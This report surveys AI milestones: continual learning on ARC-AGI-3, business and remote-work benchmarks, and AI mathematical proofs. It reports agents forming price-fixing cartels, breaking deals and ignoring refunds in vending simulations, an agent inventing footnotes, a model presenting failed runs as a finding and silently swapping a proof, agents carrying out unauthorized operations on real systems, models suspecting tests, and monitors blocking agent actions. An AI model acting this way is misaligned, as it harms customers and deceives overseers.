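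The foundation thinks heavy practice, deliberate or not, inflated scores on the first two versions. A company can have a model invent similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. As evidence, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 correctly used ARC's matching of numbers to colors while solving a puzzle, though the testers' prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colors. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material.

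For the third version, the designers made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them largely different mechanics. They also treated two games as too similar if one short program could solve both. These precautions make solutions hard to memorize, but a company could still train a model to explore grid games in general.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes some evidence that this happened with Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 was level with two other models and improved on Opus 4.8 far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It could state the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results fit training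 on that genre of game, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize credits Opus 5's lead on ARC-AGI-3 to better reasoning, and both explanations could be true.

Astra's scores outside the games are mixed. The Next Web notes that at launch Astra only matched its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. If Astra had become much better at learning anything new, one might have expected a higher score. But the index may have been a poor measure of that ability, and Artificial Analysis replaced it with a harder version the next day.

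Practice can explain only part of Astra's performance. The foundation argued in the spring that reasoning models work where they already have enough knowledge of a field and an exact way to check success. The private games contain no words or real-world objects, and the player gets little feedback before completing a level. Yet with the adapter, Astra needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. A skeptic can say that training on similar games supplied the missing knowledge, but "similar" would then have to include games whose rules and goals the model had never seen. That is much broader than the similarity assumed in the claim that models can solve only problems very close to their training examples.

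### Notes, long context and changes to the model

Winning an unfamiliar game shows that a model can learn during a session, but learning on the job also requires keeping what it learns, as an employee does. AI systems can use past experience in several ways, which differ in how long the benefit lasts.

The simplest way for a model to learn on the job is through its context, the text it can currently see. A long context lets it use something that happened hours ago, but the information is gone once the session ends unless someone saves it. An agent can also write notes to a file and read them in a later session. Neither method changes the network's weights. That requires more training, which developers normally do before releasing a new version. Test-time training, the technique behind the best results in the 2024 ARC contest, is a partial exception. The system trains briefly on a puzzle's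 examples before answering it, but the aim is to solve that puzzle, not to become permanently better at a job.

Patel and others who call continual learning the missing ability are asking for lasting improvement from experience. An employer shouldn't care whether that improvement is stored in the model's weights or in a file of notes, as long as the agent gets better. Notes work well for facts and explicit rules, such as a client's refusal to fly before nine, but they may work badly for skills that are hard to put into words. As notes pile up, the agent also has to decide which ones to read.

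In OpenAI's experiment with Sol, changing only the memory and leaving the weights the same tripled the score. This suggests that some apparent failures to learn are failures of the surrounding software. In another setup, where Astra could write and run code, it built a small library of tools for the maze game. It began with navigation, added combat and patrols, and wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. Astra was learning from experience in a practical sense, though only within one game.

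The software company Agno tested whether one model's notes help a different model later. GPT-5.6 played the 25 public games and wrote manuals for them. With the manuals, Google's smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42, up from 37.33 without them, and used a third as many output tokens per game.

These are a vendor's own figures, but the effect is very large. Written experience can outlast a session and even pass from one model to another. The weakness is that Gemini played the same games the manuals described, like a person using a walkthrough. An office assistant needs to apply what it learned from last month's bookings to a trip nobody has planned before. Writing manuals from 20 games and then testing on five others would have come closer to measuring that.

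### What long games add

Commercial video games take much longer to finish than ARC's puzzles. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, and Strands Agents says that Anthropic's Fable 5 did the same from screenshots. Players must pursue distant goals, manage a team and remember where to go next, so finishing the game is decent evidence that a model can stay on track for a long time.

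Finishing FireRed is weaker evidence of learning because the game came out in 2004 and the web is full of guides to it, so a model may know the route before it starts. Sol could finish FireRed and still score only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI took this contrast as a sign that something was wrong with the harness. OpenAI was partly right, but even with better memory, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

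A better example is Slay the Spire 2, a strategy card game released after Sol's knowledge cutoff. The researcher Ethan Mollick showed Sol beating one of its randomized daily challenges. Sol couldn't have memorized that challenge, though it probably knew a lot about the first Slay the Spire. This was a single win with no success rate, so it shows only peak performance. OpenAI mentions only the first stages of a third game, Baba Is You, where players change the rules by pushing words around. These results fall far short of the "almost any new video game" in Marcus's bet with Brundage.

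### A test that lasts three months

A skeptic who thinks continual learning is the missing ability might be persuaded by an agent that is measurably better in its third month on a job than in its first. The improvement could come from automatic changes to the agent's notes or weights, but not from its developer retraining it or releasing a new model.

A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because the work might get easier or customers might learn to give clearer instructions. Researchers could run a second copy of the agent on the same work and erase its memory every night. If M is the success rate of the agent that keeps its memory and W is that of the copy whose memory they erase, then:

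learning gain = (M₃ − M₁) − (W₃ − W₁)

where the numbers stand for the month. Suppose the first agent improves from 60% to 78% and the second from 60% to 65%. Five points of the improvement then have nothing to do with memory, and 13 come from experience. The month-three tasks would have to be new, so that the agent couldn't succeed just by looking up an old answer. Testers should also check that it hadn't become worse at anything it could do before.

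The results would be more informative if new human employees did the same job for comparison, since nobody knows in advance how much three months of experience improves performance in it. If the people gained 15 points and the agent gained 13, it would be hard to keep arguing that learning on the job is the ability AI lacks, at least for that kind of work. If the agent gained only two points to the people's 15, that would support the objection much more strongly than any game score could.

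An agent that passed would also make some safety testing out of date. Developers test a model before release, but by the third month the agent would be acting on experience that no tester had examined. If the agent stored what it learned in a file of notes, supervisors could read the file and delete the bad ones, but changes to its weights would be much harder to inspect.

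## Can AI agents run a business or do a remote job unaided?

An agent that improves over three months on a job must still do it well enough for someone to pay for it. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now heads Microsoft AI, proposed testing this by having an AI system turn $100,000 into $1 million. Others look for a drop-in remote worker, an AI system that could fill a remote job with no more adaptation than a new human employee needs. No agent is known to have done either. But the share of one set of freelance projects that the best agent completed to a client's standard rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026.

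### A million dollars in a few months

Suleyman complained that when a system passes the Turing test, we learn nothing about what it can do or whether it can plan (Fortune, 2023). In his version, the AI has to come up with a product, write a business plan, find a manufacturer and put the product on sale. Its instruction is to make money "on a retail web platform in a few months" (quoted in Analytics India Magazine). He has said he wants to know if a machine can make a meaningful impact in the world, not "whether the machine is intelligent as such" (Information Age, *A new Turing test should see if AI can make money*).

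The test requires market judgment, negotiation, bookkeeping and the ability to pursue one goal for months. An agent could fail because it lacks any one of these, or just because it picked a bad product. Hackaday's *The Turing Test Is Dead, Long Live the Turing Test* (2023) objects that most people would fail too, which is a good reason not to treat an agent's failure as evidence that it falls short of human ability.

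A pass could also mean little, because the test requires only one success. In a fair gamble, someone who stakes $100,000 on reaching $1 million succeeds at most one time in ten. If 20 developers each let an agent take such a gamble, the chance that at least one succeeds is up to 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, and the failures would probably go unreported. Limiting the agent to a retail platform rules out roulette, but not spending everything on one fashionable product. Users are already trying things like this casually. According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Ethan Mollick asked Anthropic's newest model to start a profitable business, among other challenges. The more people try, the less one reported success means. Three successes in three attempts announced beforehand would be much better evidence, since fair gambles would produce that at most one time in a thousand.

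An agent could also put thousands of poor products on sale and let customers find the few worth buying. A developer could quietly choose the product or supply the business contacts. If "make $1 million" means revenue, an agent could pass by selling many goods at a loss. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has used an even weaker standard. R&D World reports that he considered AGI achieved because an agent might create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, though he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

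In 2023 Suleyman predicted that AI would create and sell products autonomously within two years (The Decoder, *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*). In January 2026 he still called his test the next milestone he was watching for, and now specified that the agent must make the money legally (Agarwal (2026), *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*).

### Vending machines, simulated and real

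Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, tests the same idea on a much smaller scale. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had language models run a simulated vending machine. They kept each step simple to isolate long-term coherence, the ability to keep working sensibly toward a goal for a long time. The models could do the individual steps, but their performance often deteriorated over long runs.

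Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, while Gemini 3 Pro ended with just under $5,500.

Opus 4.6 therefore multiplied its money about 16 times, more than the tenfold increase Suleyman requires. But one machine can sell only a limited number of drinks, so starting with $100,000 would not have produced $1.6 million. Newer benchmarks cover larger businesses. *AutoVend* (2026) lists one with a supermarket and another with up to four online stores sharing a warehouse. It also points out that a final balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed, which is also true of Suleyman's million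 dollars.

Andon Labs also makes models compete. In one round, covered in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that the competitors set a minimum price, and soon sold below it. Agents in these simulations have repeatedly formed price-fixing cartels. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.7 ignored hundreds of refund requests for faulty goods, while GPT-5.5 paid them all and still earned more in the competition. The models had instructions to do whatever it took to maximize their balance. Their misconduct therefore isn't a fair guide to how they would act for a careful employer, but it does suggest that Suleyman was right to add the word "legally".

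A simulation has no real customers, and a model may notice this. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that its November 2026 models are more likely than its other recent models to suspect they are being tested, which makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. It lost money, selling metal cubes below cost and letting customers talk it into discounts. An ordinary shop might have been easier, because the customers were mostly Anthropic employees who knew they were dealing with an AI and enjoyed seeing what they could get away with. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is also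 far behind today's best models.

Andon Labs has since tested agents called Luna and Mona as managers of physical shops. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a company profile, reports that Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and deliberately took a loss on one event to gain exposure. Sales alone don't show that Mona could keep a shop open.

### Replacing a remote employee

A new remote employee typically gets a laptop, some accounts and a week or two of explanations. An AI drop-in remote worker would have to manage with about the same. It would need to reliably find out what its colleagues want, use the company's existing software, remember last month's decisions and ask when instructions are unclear. Nilsson's employment test covers a far wider range of jobs but is less strict about how much adaptation a machine may need.

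A company could seem to have an AI agent that does a remote job unaided if it chose a job that consists of one routine task, or spent a year rebuilding its procedures around the agent. Layoffs are weak evidence too. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. But some of those companies may have had other reasons and preferred to credit AI, and the remaining employees may have taken over much of the work.

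A better trial would give an agent and a new human employee the same job, onboarding and access. It would also record how many hours other people spent helping each one, since human labor is easiest to hide in that help. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison on a large scale, so the debate relies on tests of separate projects.

### From six freelance projects to 99

The best known of these is the Remote Labor Index (RLI). For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly through the freelance platform Upwork. They include architectural plans, product designs, animated videos and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some cost over $10,000. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The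 agent succeeds only if a "reasonable client" would accept its work as the commissioned work. Three people judge each project and the majority decides, with 94.4% agreement between evaluators (Scale AI, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*).

At launch the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the failures, including childlike drawings, and missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported much better results in July 2026. According to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), Anthropic then published still higher scores when it released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The project counts below are calculated from the percentages.

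| Agent or model | Published | Share of projects | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The score has doubled about every three months, which is one of the fastest improvements on any test of real work and is hard to reconcile with the view that progress has leveled off. That pace can't continue for long, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

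Some of the gain came from better test conditions. The launch agents could spend up to $30 per project. By July, most models had $50 and Fable 5 had $150, with up to 24 hours per project, a full desktop of professional software and a second agent that criticized the work until the first had fixed it. If Fable 5 had spent its whole budget every time, each accepted project would have cost about $949 ($150 / 0.158), more than the average professional's $633. The real cost was lower because most runs stopped before the limit, but the $949 excludes the time a client would spend finding the one acceptable project in six.

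The client can't safely leave checking the work to another AI. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models. But it was much too lenient on newer ones, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work when people had accepted 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive AI-generated picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a judge could catch only by opening the 3D file.

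The July results also show the limits of time horizons, because for remote work in general, the length of a task is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. Models were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer. They finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

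RLI also leaves out much of what an employee does. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes customer service, tutoring and other work that requires dealing with a client, as well as work whose results take a long time to appear. Hinchcliffe, who expects AI to disrupt work severely, still warns that 41.3% isn't the share of jobs that AI can do.

### Expert scores on tasks, failure on projects

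OpenAI's GDPval also consists of realistic job tasks, but models did well on it much sooner. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), GPT-5.2 reached parity with human experts on GDPval. The same model completed 2.5% of RLI projects.

Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, while RLI has far more design, audio and video. The two benchmarks' tasks also differ in how much of the work someone has done before the agent starts. Whoever writes a well-specified task decides what the problem is, gathers the relevant documents and says what the result should look like. In an ordinary job, those steps may be the hardest part. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, apply this criticism to both benchmarks. They expect higher scores to go with more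 usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained for even a high score to show that AI can do a whole profession.

Many GDPval scores now compare models with one another. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Opus 5 scored over 100 points higher than Fable 5 on a version of GDPval that uses Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of direct comparisons, but it doesn't show whether a client would have accepted either model's answer.

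Agents that perform well on average can still fail completely at particular tasks, as Epoch AI found when it tested them on its own staff's work. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho asked agents to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model, write an article from supplied data, and copy a finished article into two publishing systems, and they failed at all three. Copying the article takes Ho about two hours of tedious work, but one agent invented the footnotes and at one point had its cursor over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho estimated a 5 to 10% chance that AI would succeed at each task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by dates ranging from late 2027 to early 2029.

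By October, Epoch had tested newer models on a wider range of its work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. A model with a 65% chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. Some mistakes were also serious. Astra ran an experiment on other models with a limit so tight that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models.

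The people who judged this work may have been strict because the AI could replace them. But Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch dropped chart-making from the test and now partly automates it.

This may also explain why some measures of AI at work rise smoothly while others jump. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They show broad, continuous improvement and little sign of sudden leaps. Yet the best RLI score nearly doubled with a single release, Fable 5.2. Steady improvement can produce such a jump because a client either accepts the work or doesn't, and many projects may have been just below the standard before that release. If so, low scores on whole projects are a poor reason to expect slow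 progress.

### What companies report

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention, so counting them all as unaided would more than double the number the agents completed alone. Anthropic's figures also include supervised work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Anthropic has not found full autonomy in any area of AI research and development it measures. These companies have the best access to the models and the most expertise in using them, so if drop-in remote workers existed, they would probably have them first.

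Use of AI agents is spreading faster than measurable benefit. McKinsey's August 2026 survey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents who reported any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. Skeptics can fairly cite that figure, but the question was yes-or-no, so it can't show whether the effect grew at firms that already had one. In a press release from Upwork, the Stanford economist Nick Bloom described a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in which most reported little measurable impact so far.

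Clients still hire freelancers in the market that RLI imitates. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. In Upwork's own data, contracts for AI-generated creative work grew by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13%. Clients seem to be hiring people who use AI, as one would expect while agents can do much of a project but seldom all of it.

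This is strong evidence that agents weren't drop-in workers in 2026, since companies would need very little reorganization to use a drop-in worker. It doesn't rule out rapid change, because companies need time to reorganize around a new model.

### Dangerous before employable

An employer wants presentable work that follows instructions, on nearly every attempt. An agent can do serious damage without meeting any of those conditions. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 carried out long, unauthorized operations on real companies' systems. In summer 2026, the best published RLI score was 15.8%.

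Suleyman's test would also be late to detect agents that can support themselves. *Vending-Bench* notes that the ability to acquire capital has both useful and dangerous applications, and an agent needs far less than $1 million to stay running. If its computing costs $50 a day, it must earn about $18,000 a year, roughly a fiftieth of the $900,000 gain Suleyman requires. The agent could also earn the money by fraud, which his test now forbids.

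AI research may be the most important case, because agents can speed it up without being able to run a project alone. METR estimates, with many uncertainties, that Anthropic's internal models roughly double the company's pace of AI progress, according to Denar.mk. If that is approximately right, agents could help developers reach dangerous systems sooner, even if no ordinary company would hire those agents.

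Unreliability offers some protection, because companies hesitate to give an unreliable agent money, passwords or control of important systems. But they can hand over a great deal of supervised work before an agent can replace a remote worker. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on its most-used internal platform. Monitoring software checked their actions before they took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, according to Business Today. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, so the software blocked over 21,000, though not all of them would have done harm.

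## Have AI systems made scientific or mathematical discoveries?

Making discoveries is easier for AI systems than doing a job in one respect, because they don't have to perform at their best consistently. By late November 2026, AI systems had proved several important mathematical statements that people had tried for decades to settle, and software had confirmed some of the proofs. They have discovered much less in the natural sciences, and people still seem to choose most of the questions.

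### Why skeptics asked for discoveries

A model can't have memorized the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. If Ruthenis is right that models can't get far beyond their training data, they should do well on exams but discover almost nothing important. Marcus put Nobel-caliber discoveries on the list for his bet with Brundage. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. The mathematician Alain Connes called them "totally inaccessible to computers" at the time, according to The Week's *Proof*.

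A claimed discovery has to meet four conditions before it counts against this kind of skepticism:

- Nobody had already found the answer.
- No person supplied the decisive idea.
- Specialists consider the result important.
- Someone independent of the developer has checked it.

Outsiders have the most trouble with the second condition, because they rarely see everything that people told the model.

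### From AlphaEvolve to the Erdős problems

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a computer program. A second program scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method, and anyone can check the result by working through the algebra. Google DeepMind also reported that, on more than 50 open problems, the system matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. People chose the problems and wrote the scoring programs, and the system found the improvements. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models only repeat what they have read, though a skeptic could give much of the credit to the search procedure.

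An early claim that AI had solved open Erdős problems, a large collection of questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, was wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten that were previously unsolved. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks the problems, explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed (The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*), which made it a useful literature search but not a discovery.

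Genuine solutions followed within months. Lean FRO, a nonprofit that develops a language for writing proofs that software can check, lists proofs of previously open Erdős problems among the events of January 2026. It credits the proofs to people and AI working together, so they meet the first condition but do not clearly meet the second.

### Ten problems with the answers locked away

In February 2026, 11 mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof to test whether AI could prove results without relying on existing proofs or human help. It consisted of ten lemmas, minor theorems of the kind a professor might give a talented graduate student. The mathematicians had proved all ten but kept their proofs encrypted, and they banned any mathematical input from people. Howlett (2026) reported in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that in the mathematicians'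 own trials, AI models produced a confident proof of every lemma, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed, leaving one clear success.

OpenAI entered separately and thought that six of its ten solutions had a high chance of being correct. However, mathematicians had given its models "expert feedback", which the rules did not allow. Readers also soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six.

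The setters' trials also provide some evidence against simple retrieval. A sketch of the solution to the first problem was available in a web archive, but the models still couldn't fill in the gaps. Solving the problems evidently took more than copying a source, and the models at that time often lacked the ability to do it.

FrontierMath Erdős, a later test, uses 68 Erdős problems that were still open. GPT-6 Astra solved two on a fixed budget. Across all attempts it reportedly solved five for over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution. That is cheap for an important theorem, but an unsolved Erdős problem isn't necessarily important, and the same amount is expensive for a minor result.

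### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) said the proof would be by far the most important an AI model had found, if it held up.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f  and  ∇ · u = 0

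Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure and f is an outside force. The term Δu represents viscosity, which smooths the flow, and the second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. The problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in finite time.

OpenAI's proof shows that a solution of the Navier-Stokes equations can blow up in finite time if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid, which the Clay Institute's statement of the problem allows. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University, have rewritten the argument for human readers. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) constructs a vortex that collapses toward a point while spinning ever faster. The vortex almost satisfies the equations but leaves a large error in a ring-shaped region around its axis.

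Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, then remove the error with short-wavelength ripples. Differences in speed within the vortex make each ripple grow until viscosity damps it. Meanwhile, the momentum that the ripples carry cancels the error on average. This leaves smaller errors, which further corrections reduce, and so on without end. Whatever remains is smooth enough to serve as the outside force. The corrections stay inside the ring, so they don't stop the speed outside it from growing at least in proportion to

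(1 − t)^(−(1 + δ)/2)

where δ is a small positive number. The speed therefore becomes infinite at time t = 1.

Parts of the proof resemble earlier work. Lei and Ren point out that mathematicians had already used small oscillations to produce a chosen average force, and that others had studied ripples in shearing flows. A skeptic could call the proof a recombination of known ideas, but if recombination can settle a question that had been open for about 90 years, it includes much of what mathematicians do, and being restricted to it isn't much of a limit on AI.

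OpenAI's researchers chose the problem and organized the work. They first had nearly 100 agents spend about 50 hours on an easier question about fluids without viscosity. About 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Nothing published so far shows a person supplying the central construction.

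Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this but has said it acted on rumors that they had solved a related problem (Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026)). Even a rumor like that is useful, because it suggests that a solution is within reach. According to Lei and Ren, the two constructions work differently. Alpöge and Buckmaster's published work amplifies finer and finer layers of oscillation, each built on the flow before it, while OpenAI's ripples cancel the error in a collapsing vortex. That makes wholesale copying less likely, but OpenAI could still have used a hint from their work without it showing in the final proof.

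### What the computer checked

OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, the language that Lean FRO develops. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the Lean version doesn't match the written proof. In one lemma, for example, the written proof claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean version proves a weaker bound that uses five. Elsewhere the Lean version reaches a different bound by a different argument.

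This criticism doesn't undermine the theorem, because the Lean code still proves it, but readers can't assume that the written paper is correct. Bastounis and colleagues show how easily a written proof and its Lean version can differ. In their example, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a false proof of a true statement into Lean, and the model produced a correct proof instead without noting the change. OpenAI has said that its models may have found two distinct proofs of the Navier–Stokes result (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*).

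Other mathematicians are already using the result. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) starts from OpenAI's solution and constructs another that blows up close to any given smooth flow. Together with Lei and Ren's rewriting, this is good evidence that specialists consider the proof important. The Clay Institute will take longer to decide, because a solution must appear in a qualifying publication and win general acceptance, and at least two years must then pass (International Business Times, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*).

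A harder version of the problem allows no outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed on 20 November to have solved it with AI help, but the proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 groups of related results. They include claims to have settled the Unique Games Conjecture, an important question in theoretical computer science, and a problem about operator algebras that dates from the 1940s. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. That makes a rough comparison with the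 earlier tests possible:

| Problems | Number | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, setters' own trials | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, fixed budget | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts | 68 | 5 | 7% |
| OpenAI's own set | about 4,000 | 372 groups of results claimed | about 9% |

The last row is the least reliable, because a group of results may not correspond to one problem and nobody independent has checked most of the results. But even by OpenAI's own count, the model failed to produce a publishable result on the great majority of the problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model couldn't solve (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)). That list would help both sides of the wider dispute, because it would show whether the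 model succeeds mainly on problems that resemble solved ones.

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The small number of withdrawals is weak evidence that the rest are correct, because specialists could not have read them all in a day and some are very hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage. About 42% of the main results have Lean versions. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs have errors, possibly serious ones.

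At least one of the claims has since gained outside support. A manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, a formula closely tied to prime numbers, has no zeros whose real part is greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies this because it says all the important zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. A proof of the full hypothesis appeared in November. If that proof is correct, the manuscript's claim is true whether or not its own argument works.

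### The Riemann hypothesis and Yang–Mills

Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Volunteers confirmed that experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

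The independent checkers matter because Lean has had faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99% confident in the result.

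The Riemann proof is therefore new, important and about as well verified as a proof of its size can be. It doesn't meet the condition about human ideas, because Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work toward a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. The proof is strong evidence of what a model can do with an expert, but weaker evidence of what it could have done with a less expert partner.

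OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, raises a different difficulty, because Lean can't settle whether a model has proved the right theorem. On 10 November a committee of five outside physicists said they were satisfied that a model had proved the theory exists in the mathematical sense, which is the first half of another Millennium problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, objects that the official problem statement specifically excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI proved.

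### Who chose the question?

So far, AI systems have solved problems posed by others much more often than they have chosen good problems or invented concepts that change how people think. These are different achievements, as Bernhard Riemann had to think of his hypothesis before anyone could try to prove it.

Some skeptics asked for AI to produce new questions or concepts before it had solved a major posed problem. In March 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued that great scientists stand out by asking questions nobody else has asked, and that current models are trained to answer questions instead. He wrote this 18 months before the Navier–Stokes proof, so he was not raising his standard in response to it. Connes had set the lower standard of solving posed problems, and his prediction has failed. Marcus's condition, a Nobel-caliber discovery, could be met by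 either an answer to an old question or a new idea. The distinction between solving posed problems and creating new concepts is real, but skeptics who began asking for new concepts only after September 2026 deserve less credit for it.

There are hints that models also come up with research questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI could have thought of some of the questions in the 722 manuscripts, because those questions were so specific or went against expert opinion. They suspected that the model had generated the questions itself. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked, and it hasn't published the prompts, which would probably settle the matter.

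New concepts are harder to spot. Maynard said that mathematicians "really wanted to know why" the Riemann hypothesis was true, and Alpöge says he doesn't yet fully understand his own proof. Those 17 million lines may contain an important new idea or only an enormous calculation. A reasonable signpost would be whether mathematicians outside the AI companies adopt a definition or method that an AI system introduced.

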